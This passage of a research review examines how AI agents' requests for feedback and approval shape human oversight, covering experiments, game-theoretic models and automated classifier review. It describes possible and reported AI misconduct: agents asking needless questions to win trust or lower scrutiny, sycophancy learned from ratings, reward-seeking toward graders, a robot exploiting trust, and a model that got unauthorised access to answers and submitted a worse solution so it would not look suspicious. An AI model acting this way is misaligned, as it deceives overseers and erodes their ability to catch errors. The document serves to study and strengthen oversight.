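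The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so the doubt didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People who saw first-person doubt were almost as accurate on the answers without it (73.6%) as on the answers with it (75.7%). A few hedges seem to have made them more careful about every answer, although the estimates are imprecise. Flagging some outputs could also have the opposite effect and make the rest look safe. There is a hint of this in the group that saw impersonal doubt, who agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% agreement among people who never saw a hedge.

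Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In a test reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% when it began "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 responses. The smaller differences between phrases may therefore be noise, but the overall range is far too wide to be explained that way.

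What a system includes with its answer also affects how much people rely on it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. Drawing on the same research, Zheng and colleagues add that explanations can increase reliance, and that both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. An agent that explains each command might therefore get more approvals, even for unsafe commands.

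Of these methods, only changing how a warning looks has evidence from several weeks of use. It comes from a field experiment in which Vance, Jenkins and colleagues varied the appearance of permission warnings. The experiments on forcing, doubt and clarifying questions each took about 15 to 20 minutes, too short to show whether the effects last. People might use a 30-second wait to think the first ten times, then start doing something else while they wait.

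Varied warnings counter habituation, but they don't make a dangerous command easier to understand. They could also lose their effect if a developer sees a hundred a day, far more than most phone users see. A plan has an advantage because its content changes every time without the designer having to vary it.

### What clarifying questions do to the review that follows

Zheng and colleagues tested whether clarifying questions affect how carefully people review, even though such questions normally come before there is anything to review. Half of the 180 participants answered two questions before each recommendation. Each question offered two options, a form much like the one Claude Code uses.

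In the smart-lock task, the brief said the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to fit it themselves or pay someone else to. If the user chose to fit it themselves, the recommendation matched that choice, but the faulty version included a mounting bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The brief stayed on screen, so people could find the error by checking the recommendation against it.

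| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, no planted error | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, planted error | 39% | 52% |
| Described the planted error when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

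All of these differences were significant except the one in how often people described the error. People who answered questions were happier and faster, and they accepted more recommendations, whether good or bad.

If a request for changes counts as an objection, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, which is practically the same. People were less ready to object when there were questions. Some of this decrease was justified, because the recommendations fitted their preferences better. Requests for changes based on personal taste dropped from 19% of recommendations to 11%.

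People lost vigilance mostly on the topics the assistant had asked about, which a general drop in readiness to object doesn't explain. When the error concerned one of those topics, they accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations and described the error in 23%. When it concerned the one topic the assistant hadn't asked about, they accepted 43% and described the error in 37%, close to the results for people who got no questions at all.

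Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that they and the assistant settled the installation by discussing it, or they may see their own choice reflected in the text and stop reading. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the assistant always followed people's answers. A version in which the assistant asked the questions but ignored the answers could distinguish between them, though it might also annoy people enough to make them check more.

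The effect on trust is less clear. Scores on three standard trust questions didn't differ significantly between the groups, but 81% of those who answered clarifying questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final recommendation more. People may be poor judges of what changed their trust, or they may have trusted this recommendation more without trusting the assistant more in general. People checked less even though their general trust in the assistant didn't measurably rise, so a researcher who used only a trust questionnaire would have missed this.

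The questions made people feel better understood (5.4 versus 4.9 out of 7), but they didn't make the assistant seem clearly more competent. People rated its recommendations as slightly more useful and its ability to produce suitable plans slightly higher, though neither difference was significant.

Participants did not have to use the lock they chose, which may have made all of them less careful. Of the 180 participants, 143 said that they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI, but many of those 143 must have accepted recommendations that violated a requirement printed beside the recommendation.

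### More questions and worse questions

Zheng and colleagues used only two questions per task. Two researchers rated 54 candidate questions and kept the best 18, which participants rated about 8 out of 10 for usefulness on average. Worse questions might have different effects. Zheng and colleagues cite 2023 work on web search by Jie Zou and others, which found that good clarifying questions led people to explore in more depth and search better, while poor ones hindered them. They also cite 2026 work by Gyuyeon Jung and others, which found that clarifying questions can raise trust and confidence but take more mental effort.

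People will answer several questions before getting advice if the subject matters to them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports a small study in which 8 of 10 participants preferred a health assistant that asked questions for four turns before answering to one that answered immediately and asked afterwards. One said it felt like "having real conversations with someone". The questions were more suitable for people trying to work out what might be causing their symptoms than for people with other needs, and the researchers later tested versions that also gave an immediate answer. The study compared the order of questions and answers, not the number of questions, and the participants' preferences don't show how critically they read the advice.

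*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions also take different amounts of effort to answer. It describes a way to train AI assistants to ask more informative clarifying questions, but it uses simulated users, so it can't show whether real people would trust such an assistant more or check its work less. An experiment could fill much of this gap by having an assistant ask people two, five or ten questions, some of them pointless, and planting an error in its final answer.

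### "Is this right?" and "What would make this fail?"

When an agent asks "Is this right?", the overseer tends to look for signs that it is. For example, they might see that the command names the correct folder and say yes. Interviewers learn to avoid leading questions because people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

"What would make this fail?" presupposes that a problem is possible, so the overseer has to think of one to answer. If the AI system wants to delete a folder, for example, the overseer might wonder whether it holds the only copy of last month's orders, and then check. They also can't answer with one click. That may matter more than the negative wording, because "Is anything wrong?" is also negative but is easy to dismiss with "no".

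This argument comes mainly from research on surveys and interviews. Experiments with AI systems support parts of it but don't compare these two wordings. Danry and colleagues found that people did better with questions than with explanations, which suggests that people reason more when they have to supply the answer. Buçinca and colleagues list asking someone to rule out an alternative as a way to force careful thinking, but they didn't test it.

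Zheng and colleagues' data suggest that asking for a specific failure might help because people rarely act on a vague suspicion. After the experiment, the researchers explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 92% of the time when they said they had noticed nothing, 90% when they said they had only suspected something was wrong, and 24% when they said they had noticed the specific problem. A question that turned vague suspicion into a definite objection could therefore help people catch many more errors. However, these results rely on people's recollections, and some may have said they had suspected an error only because they had just been told about it.

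Asking overseers what could fail might also produce false alarms. If 1 command in 100 is dangerous, the question has no useful answer for the other 99, and overseers may invent problems or start typing "nothing". The question makes more sense for a plan or a rare, irreversible action than for every command. A fair test would give overseers the same requests in different wordings, then count the planted errors they catch and the harmless actions they refuse.

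### Careful checking and satisfied users

Forms of request that improve checking can also make a product less appealing. In the medical experiment, first-person expressions of doubt made people more accurate but lowered their intention to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Their beliefs about its trustworthiness hardly changed (3.90 against 3.86), though one participant found it too "non-committal" to trust.

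Buçinca and colleagues report a similar trade-off for forcing, but the evidence that people disliked it is weaker than their abstract suggests. Average ratings of trust and preference were slightly lower with forcing, but neither difference was significant. People did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. The main support for the trade-off is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Some of that correlation may reflect differences between people, since someone inclined to trust the AI will both rate it highly and follow its mistakes, whatever the design.

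Forcing may also help some people more than others. People who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly at finding the best replacement ingredient when the AI was wrong, and the rest did not. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler task of spotting which ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

A company that chose between designs by satisfaction scores would tend to keep clarifying questions and drop first-person expressions of doubt. It would be unlikely to notice the harm, because people who miss an error don't yet know they have a reason to complain. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a recommendation with a planted error scored only 0.35 points lower for usefulness on a seven-point scale. The buyer of the smart lock would discover the problem when the bracket didn't arrive, long after rating the conversation.

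People do want some safeguards. The airline pilots wanted to be asked for consent, mainly because it gave them control, but their preference did not show how well they used it. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, design guidance based partly on Danry and colleagues' work, warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users. Such tests would have to measure how many errors those users catch, as well as whether they like being questioned.

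## Could an AI ask in order to win trust or lower scrutiny?

The clarifying questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment left people more satisfied and more willing to accept faulty work, even though the researchers had chosen the questions to be useful. If a system learned that questions have this effect, it might ask unnecessary ones. Whether that would count as manipulation depends on why the system asks.

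### Three reasons for the same question

Suppose the coding agent asks the developer which of two folders holds the only copy of last month's orders. It may ask because it really can't tell and would often delete the wrong folder if it guessed.

But the agent may also ask out of something like habit, with no aim concerning the developer. This could happen if people gave higher ratings to training sessions with questions like this one, and training then made such questions more frequent. Or the agent may ask because it predicts that the developer will then trust it more or check its work less.

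The wording could be identical each time. What differs is what would make the request disappear:

| Why the agent asks | The request would disappear if |
|---|---|
| It is likely to be wrong without the answer | It already knew the answer |
| Raters liked similar requests | Training no longer rewarded them |
| It predicts an effect on the overseer's trust or scrutiny | The request no longer had that effect |

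A request can have more than one of these causes. Ratings can also teach an agent to ask at the right moments, so a request shaped by training isn't necessarily bad. Even a request chosen for its effect on the overseer can be harmless. The shelf-picking robot's designers, for example, openly programmed it to ask when it estimated that its supervisor's trust was low. The worrying case is an agent that chooses requests for their effect when nobody has decided it should, and leaves the overseer with a false picture of its abilities.

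### People who ask to make an impression

People sometimes ask for feedback to influence how others see them. Elizabeth Morrison and Robert Bies argued in 1991 that employees consider how a request will make them look before deciding whether to ask. *Reflections on the looking glass* (2003), a review of research on feedback in organisations, lists the wish to enhance or protect one's image among the motives for asking.

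The wish to look good can also make people ask less. In *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize* (Ashford and Northcraft, 1992), 67 students played a manager answering ten office memos and could ask for feedback after each one. They asked for less feedback when observers were watching, even when they had been told that most people asked after nearly every memo. An AI system trained to look competent might similarly stay silent when it should ask, which would be harder to notice than a needless question.

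In a second study, 312 managers at a college read about a colleague called Bob, who asked for either feedback on a presentation or a copy of an article. When Bob had a superior record, asking for feedback raised the average rating of his ability and potential from 3.80 to 4.18. When his record was average, the rating hardly changed (2.96 against 2.93). If people judged machines the same way, requests for feedback would mostly help systems that had already earned some trust. But the managers read only one paragraph about an imaginary colleague, and might respond differently to a real one who asked every day.

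Asking for advice can also make the asker look more competent, according to *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer, 2015). In one of its experiments, summarised in Florida Tech's *Seek Advice!*, 170 people worked on a brainteaser and then received a message from a partner. It read either "I hope it went well" or the same words followed by a request for advice. People who got the request rated their partner as more competent. According to Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*, the researchers' explanation is that a request flatters the adviser, whose increased self-confidence then improves their opinion of the asker.

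The effect depends on how difficult the task is, whether the asker approaches the adviser personally, and how much the adviser knows about the subject. Harvard later sought the retraction of four papers that Gino had co-authored, over concerns about data tampering, according to Many Co-Authors, a project in which her co-authors report where their data came from. The advice paper was not one of the four, and Gino has denied wrongdoing.

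Neither study tested how people judge a machine. The partner in the brainteaser experiment was a computer simulation, but participants thought it was a person in the same room. The closest studies with machines were not replications, and their results are mixed. The robot Simon's teachers thought it was more intelligent when it asked questions, but in Zheng and colleagues' study, clarifying questions didn't make the assistant seem clearly more competent. Flattery may also work less well when people know a machine is asking.

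### How training could reward unnecessary questions

Sycophancy means telling people what pleases them instead of what is true or useful. It can arise when developers train a model on human ratings, because raters sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one. The same process could lead a model to ask questions because they please raters.

Suppose raters score whole sessions. A request at a particular step then changes the expected score by

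pv + g − c,

where p is the chance that the agent would get the step wrong without the answer, v is how much the rater would deduct for that error, g is how much they add because they like being consulted, and c is how much they deduct for the interruption. With v = 2, g = 0.1 and c = 0.3, training rewards a request only if the agent has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Its requests would then track its uncertainty fairly well. But if g is larger than c, training rewards a question at every step, including those the agent always gets right.

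Raters could easily underestimate c, because someone who scores a short conversation sees only one or two polite questions, not the fifty a user might get in an afternoon. But people who read Oh and colleagues' week-long records trusted an agent less when it asked needlessly, so ratings of longer sessions might discourage unnecessary questions.

Raters deduct points only for errors they notice, which creates a different problem with v. If they would never notice a particular error, v is zero, and training gives the agent no reason to ask about it, except that raters may like being asked. An agent could therefore learn, without any aim to deceive, to ask only about mistakes that raters would notice. Its overseer could not detect this from the requests alone.

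Training could also reward questions because they lower scrutiny. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions raised acceptance by 15 percentage points for sound recommendations and 13 for faulty ones. If a company trained an assistant to maximise acceptance, the assistant would be rewarded almost as much for asking questions when its recommendation was faulty as when it was sound. The reward would be the same whether people accepted a recommendation because it suited them better or because they had stopped reading.

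That training scheme is hypothetical, but companies have trained models on signals from users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. The company later wrote that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams and colleagues, had already examined this kind of training as a source of manipulation.

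Sycophancy can also make people depend more on a system. In experiments published in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic answers higher, had more trust in the model that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. The experiments tested flattering answers rather than questions, but they show why a developer who looked only at ratings and repeat use could miss the problem.

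### When a model acts on what it thinks its grader wants

An agent can earn high ratings without having any notion of a rater. But if it learns what the rater wants and acts on that, it might change its requests for feedback to suit whoever is judging it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to tell the two apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. They train two copies of a model on different invented documents. In one experiment, the first copy's documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second copy's documents state the reverse. The researchers then give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour.

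They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they indicated that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

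These experiments make it plausible that a model could ask for feedback because it expects a grader to approve. They don't show that any model does, since they tested promises and coding style, on versions of o3 that had not been through safety training. Pleasing a grader is a different aim from making an overseer less vigilant, but the two can overlap, because Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in everyday use as a grader.

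The method would be easy to adapt to requests. One copy of an agent could learn that graders reward frequent questions but users dislike them, and the other that users like frequent questions but graders don't reward them. Each copy needs both parts of the belief so that researchers can distinguish an agent that follows the grader against its users' wishes from one that is doing its job by asking as often as its users want.

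### When is it best to ask honestly?

Researchers can use game theory to work out what an agent with a given goal would do. In *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a robot whose only goal is to benefit a human can act at once, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. Switching off gives both of them a payoff of zero.

Suppose that deleting the backups has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it asks a human who always judges correctly, only the good deletions go ahead, and the expected value is 8. In general, the gain from asking, compared with the better of the other two options, is

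the smaller of (expected benefit of good actions) and (expected harm of bad actions),

which is 4 here. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

Asking can be worse than not asking if the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose the overseer stops a share h of the bad deletions and refuses a share r of the good ones. Asking is then worth 8(1 − r) − 4(1 − h), which is more than the 4 from not asking only if h is greater than 2r. An overseer who refuses 3% of good deletions therefore has to stop more than 6% of bad ones. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 prompts. With these numbers, a robot that cared only about the human's interests should ask early on and stop asking later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler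 to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

The game also does nothing to discourage needless questions. If the robot already knows that an action is good, a perfect human will always approve it, so asking and acting have the same payoff. Because the model has no penalty for asking, even a tiny reward for seeming cooperative would make the robot prefer to ask. A request is better evidence of uncertainty when the system is penalized for asking.

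Shared goals don't guarantee that the agent should always ask, either. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an example about deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

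| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. The human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The whole improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have refused.

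An assistant that could state which code it had would do better still. The human would then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial communication can make the assistant defer less in the best joint strategy. So even when an agent and a human have identical goals, how often the agent asks is a poor measure of how honest or cooperative it is.

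### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the problem to a long series of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change what happens only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

Their main guarantee needs two conditions. First, the interaction must be a potential game, meaning that a single shared score reflects every gain or loss that either player can cause by changing their own behaviour. Second, apart from that shared score, the human must not benefit from being asked more often. If both conditions hold, the human is no worse off whenever the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking.

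The guarantee covers only agents that ask less. If an agent gains by adding a request, the shared score rises, but the human's separate share may fall by more, because requests count as a burden under the second condition. So a system that asked in order to look cooperative could leave its overseer worse off without violating either condition. The second condition is also doubtful when people enjoy being consulted.

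A stricter version closes this gap by giving both players the same reward. That reward falls by a large amount for any unsafe action and by a small amount each time the agent asks or the human oversees. In a simulated grid of paths and lava, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Leaving later steps aside, asking and overseeing together are worthwhile if they have more than a 0.4% chance (0.2 ÷ 50) of preventing an unsafe action. A needless request lowers the agent's reward as much as the human's, so the agent has no reason to make one.

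Even then, honest asking depends on an overseer who pays attention. If the human always trusts the agent, a request changes nothing and lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, so the agent does best never to ask. If the agent never asks, the human gains nothing by overseeing. Neither can do better by changing course alone, so the pair can remain stuck with no oversight. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement exists whenever safety is achievable, but their result doesn't rule out this bad one.

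In one study, researchers trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 simulated tasks with tools such as email and smart locks. On 30 new tasks, the agent asked for input at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. This shows that training can produce requests that track risk closely, at least when the reward counts every unsafe action and every interruption. Real training rarely has such complete information, and a language model in the human's role doesn't get bored or flattered, as a real overseer might.

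The guarantee also weakens quickly when the agent has a private interest, such as being trusted with more work later. If each player's private interest is worth at most κ per step, an agent that gains by acting alone can leave the human worse off by up to 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is how much the next step counts relative to the present one. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40, nearly as much as the loss from one unsafe step in the grid.

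### A robot that exploits trust

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a human and a robot with different goals setting a table together. Both want more plates on the table, but each would prefer the other to carry them. The robot knows what the human wants, but the human doesn't know how much weight the robot gives to effort.

In one version of the example, the robot would carry four plates over two turns if the human knew its true costs. The human would score 4 and the robot 2.4. But a trusting human assumes that the robot isn't trying to influence them. If the robot brings only one plate, they conclude that carrying is hard for it and bring two themselves. The robot then scores 2.8 and the human 2.

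A more suspicious human, who realises the robot might be trying to mislead them, can still be misled if they know very little about it. If they already have good reason to think that carrying is easy for the robot, one light load doesn't persuade them otherwise, and the robot does best to carry all four plates. Knowledge of a system's real abilities, from a source other than its own behaviour, protects people better than suspicion alone.

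The researchers also had ten people balance a simulated pole with a robot. One version of the robot always helped. The other deliberately unbalanced the pole at the start, because its designers rewarded it for getting people involved. With this second version, people controlled the pole for more of the time, but the pole stayed upright for less time. They also wrongly believed that keeping the pole upright wasn't the robot's goal, yet felt they understood this version about as well as the helpful one (5.05 against 5.45 out of 7, not a significant difference).

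The robot influenced people through its actions rather than by asking questions, and it made them more involved rather than less vigilant. Such influence can also benefit the human. When Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a human pushing a table together, both did better if the robot exploited the human's trust. The study is relevant mainly because nobody programmed the robot in the plate example to mislead. Misleading was the best strategy for a robot with its own goal and an accurate model of a trusting human. A robot that asked for help with a plate it could easily carry would exploit the same trust.

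### Has anyone caught a model doing this?

None of this research looked for or found a deployed AI model that asked its overseer for feedback in order to win trust or lower scrutiny, so it is not evidence that models never do this. Overman and Bayati trained their agents to ask, the off-switch games are purely mathematical, and Højmark and colleagues did not study requests.

The closest case they mention is from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos. A model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model did not ask anyone anything, but a model that can choose an answer for its effect on a possible checker could presumably choose a question for the same reason.

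### What would reveal strategic requests?

Researchers can start by measuring whether an agent's requests track its errors. They can run the agent in a sandbox for 1,000 steps, leave its requests unanswered so that it has to guess, and record which steps it gets wrong. Suppose it gets 100 steps wrong and had asked on 80 steps, including 60 of those 100. Its requests would then clearly carry information about its errors, whatever else influences them.

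Researchers can then repeat the same steps and change only what the agent is told about its overseer. For example, the agent might ask for feedback on 120 more steps when the overseer seems distrustful. Of the 920 steps it didn't ask about before, 40 were wrong, so 120 requests placed at random would cover about five of those errors. If the new requests cover 30, the agent has become more cautious in a useful way. If they cover about five, the extra requests are unrelated to its errors and must have another explanation.

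The experiment has to keep the overseer's stated wishes the same throughout, because someone who distrusts an agent may well want it to ask more often, and an agent that respects this isn't manipulating anyone. The overseer's distrust should also have a cause unrelated to the agent's work, such as wariness of all new software. If the overseer is wary because the agent has just made several mistakes, the agent has good reason to doubt itself.

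### Could it just be bad calibration?

A sceptic can explain most suspicious requests without assuming that the agent is acting strategically. Agents often misjudge how likely they are to be wrong, so they ask about easy steps and guess at hard ones. They may also take a wary tone as a sign that the task is delicate, and ask more often but at random because they can't tell which steps are risky. That would produce the same pattern, in which the extra requests cover only five errors.

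The behaviour of current agents mostly supports the sceptic. In Oh and colleagues' tests, even the best model matched the user's wishes about when to ask only about half the time. A system that was good at winning trust would not ignore those wishes so often, because ignoring them lowers trust.

Poor calibration and rewarded habits are also simpler explanations, because they don't require the agent to have any model of the overseer's trust. Even a habit could vary with the overseer. If wary raters gave higher scores to questions during training, an agent might learn to ask more whenever someone sounds wary, without any aim. Researchers could try to distinguish this habit from a strategy by changing the agent's beliefs about what its requests achieve, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders. Changing only the overseer's apparent trust would not distinguish them, since both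 could respond to it. If an agent asked a wary overseer fewer needless questions after learning that they don't raise trust, that would be hard to explain by calibration alone.

The reason an AI asks for feedback affects how to correct it, even though an overseer who checks less will miss the same errors whatever the reason. A poorly calibrated agent should improve if its training includes more information about its own mistakes, and an agent that asks out of a rewarded habit should improve if raters stop rewarding the habit. A reward-seeking agent may be harder to correct. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against its bad behaviour might change only its beliefs about what is rewarded in particular settings. Its requests could then look honest in tests but still depend on who was judging them.

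## Which measures keep overseers attentive?

Retraining an agent can change when it asks for feedback, but the person who answers still has to notice a bad request. Some measures give routine checking to software. Others try to help people check better by testing them, warning them or changing their working conditions.

### Letting a second model review routine actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews some of the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without review, since developers can inspect those edits later. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its input contains the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves.

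The classifier works in two stages. The fast first stage errs on the side of blocking. In a test on real work by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. This cut needless blocks to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from about 7% to 17%. The 17% is based on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the true figure could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

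Anthropic later ran the classifier on the same 1,053 planted commands that its paid testers had reviewed. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), while the testers stopped 143. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Adding a tester as a second check would therefore have raised the total from 937 to 943. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for testers to catch too.

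Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. These testers had little reason to review actions that carefully.

### Does automated review reduce harm in real use?

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model scored each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows in a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

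Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to compare. Suppose the safety system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would be more common in auto mode if the system flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged each kind.

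Auto mode also wasn't yet the default, so users had chosen their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result too, since it promotes auto mode by reporting that business customers who use it produce about 25% more finished code changes. The planted-command test is better evidence because the classifier and the testers judged the same commands.

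### When does the agent still ask?

Anthropic has published the rules the classifier uses to decide what a user has authorised. Anything the agent does on its own initiative is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction, and a request to clean up old branches of a project doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. By the same logic, a developer who asked an agent to move a database hasn't authorised it to delete the backups.

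After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Auto mode blocks some actions even if the user agrees. For example, a developer who wants to send secrets outside the company has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

When the agent responds to a block by asking the user, safety depends on the user again. If every blocked command in the planted-command test had gone back to the testers and they had answered as before, they would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053 (13%). People would probably take more care with rare requests that follow a block, but Anthropic's test didn't include any.

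The main drawback of automated review is that people see less of the work. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, the classifier blocks something in about 10% of sessions, so a developer might go days without having to judge a command. When a difficult one comes up, they may know little about what the agent has been doing, which is the problem Bainbridge described in 1983. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but they have to recognise such a change in advance, because auto mode may not flag it.

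AI companies face the same problem with agents they use internally. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, reading them at that rate would take almost two years, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency. Even attentive overseers don't always stop an agent quickly. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

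### Predicting what the user would approve

Software could also reduce the number of requests by learning each user's preferences. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tested this with about 200 people who imagined training a personal assistant. For each task, they decided whether the assistant could share data such as their address or tax details. They could answer "always" or "never", or give a one-time yes or no.

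The researchers then gave a language model some of each person's answers, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly, and had it predict the rest. It was right 85.1% of the time, while always predicting "share" would have been right about 69% of the time. The model predicted "share" for 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. Its confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only about a quarter of the requests. If the assistant acted only on those predictions, users would still have to answer the other three quarters.

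Even these figures overstate how well the model predicts people's answers, because the test included only "always" and "never" answers. More than half of people's answers applied to one occasion only, and those are presumably harder to predict.

A bigger problem is that the model is scored as correct whenever it matches the user, even if the user was wrong. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant requested data that it didn't need. When people mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. A predictor trained on these answers would learn to share too much. Likewise, a predictor trained on a developer who approves every command without reading it would confidently approve every command. Anthropic's classifier partly avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules and ignores very broad permissions set by users.

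### Planting errors to test people

Airport screeners face a similar problem to people who review permission prompts, because hardly any bags contain a weapon. Many airports therefore insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real luggage, and tell screeners immediately afterwards that the item was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this lets screeners see threats more often and measures how well each screener is doing. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many test images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

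Planted targets help people find real ones in the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only a tenth of the 250 ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers mixed in extra displays with feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without reporting more Ts that weren't there. In a later experiment with 81 people, planted targets raised detection from 68.7% to 74.4%.

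The benefit didn't extend to targets that the researchers never planted. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at letters resembling the target planted most often but didn't inspect more letters in total, which may explain why they improved on only one.

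If this carries over to AI agents, a company that planted only file deletions would make its developers better at spotting deletions, but they might still approve a command that sends customer records to a stranger. The company would have to plant many kinds of dangerous command, including some nobody has seen an agent attempt. But Becker and colleagues chose letters with as little in common as possible, and they suggest that varied weapons might help people look for weapons in general.

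Students improved even when the researchers didn't tell them which targets were planted. This suggests that seeing targets more often matters most. Those who got feedback found more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but feedback made no significant difference to how much the planted targets helped, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the people in each group.

Making dangerous commands less rare requires many planted requests. If 1 real request in 100 is dangerous, raising the share to 1 in 10 takes 10 planted requests for every 100 real ones. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, reaching the same share takes 110 planted requests for every 1,000 real ones. That may be too many for developers who already complain about being interrupted.

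Measuring one person's catch rate also takes many planted commands. A developer who catches half of all dangerous commands could catch from two to eight out of ten planted ones. With 100 planted commands, the range narrows to about 40 to 60. A company could get a useful average for a whole team in a week, but it might need months to learn whether one developer's catch rate was falling.

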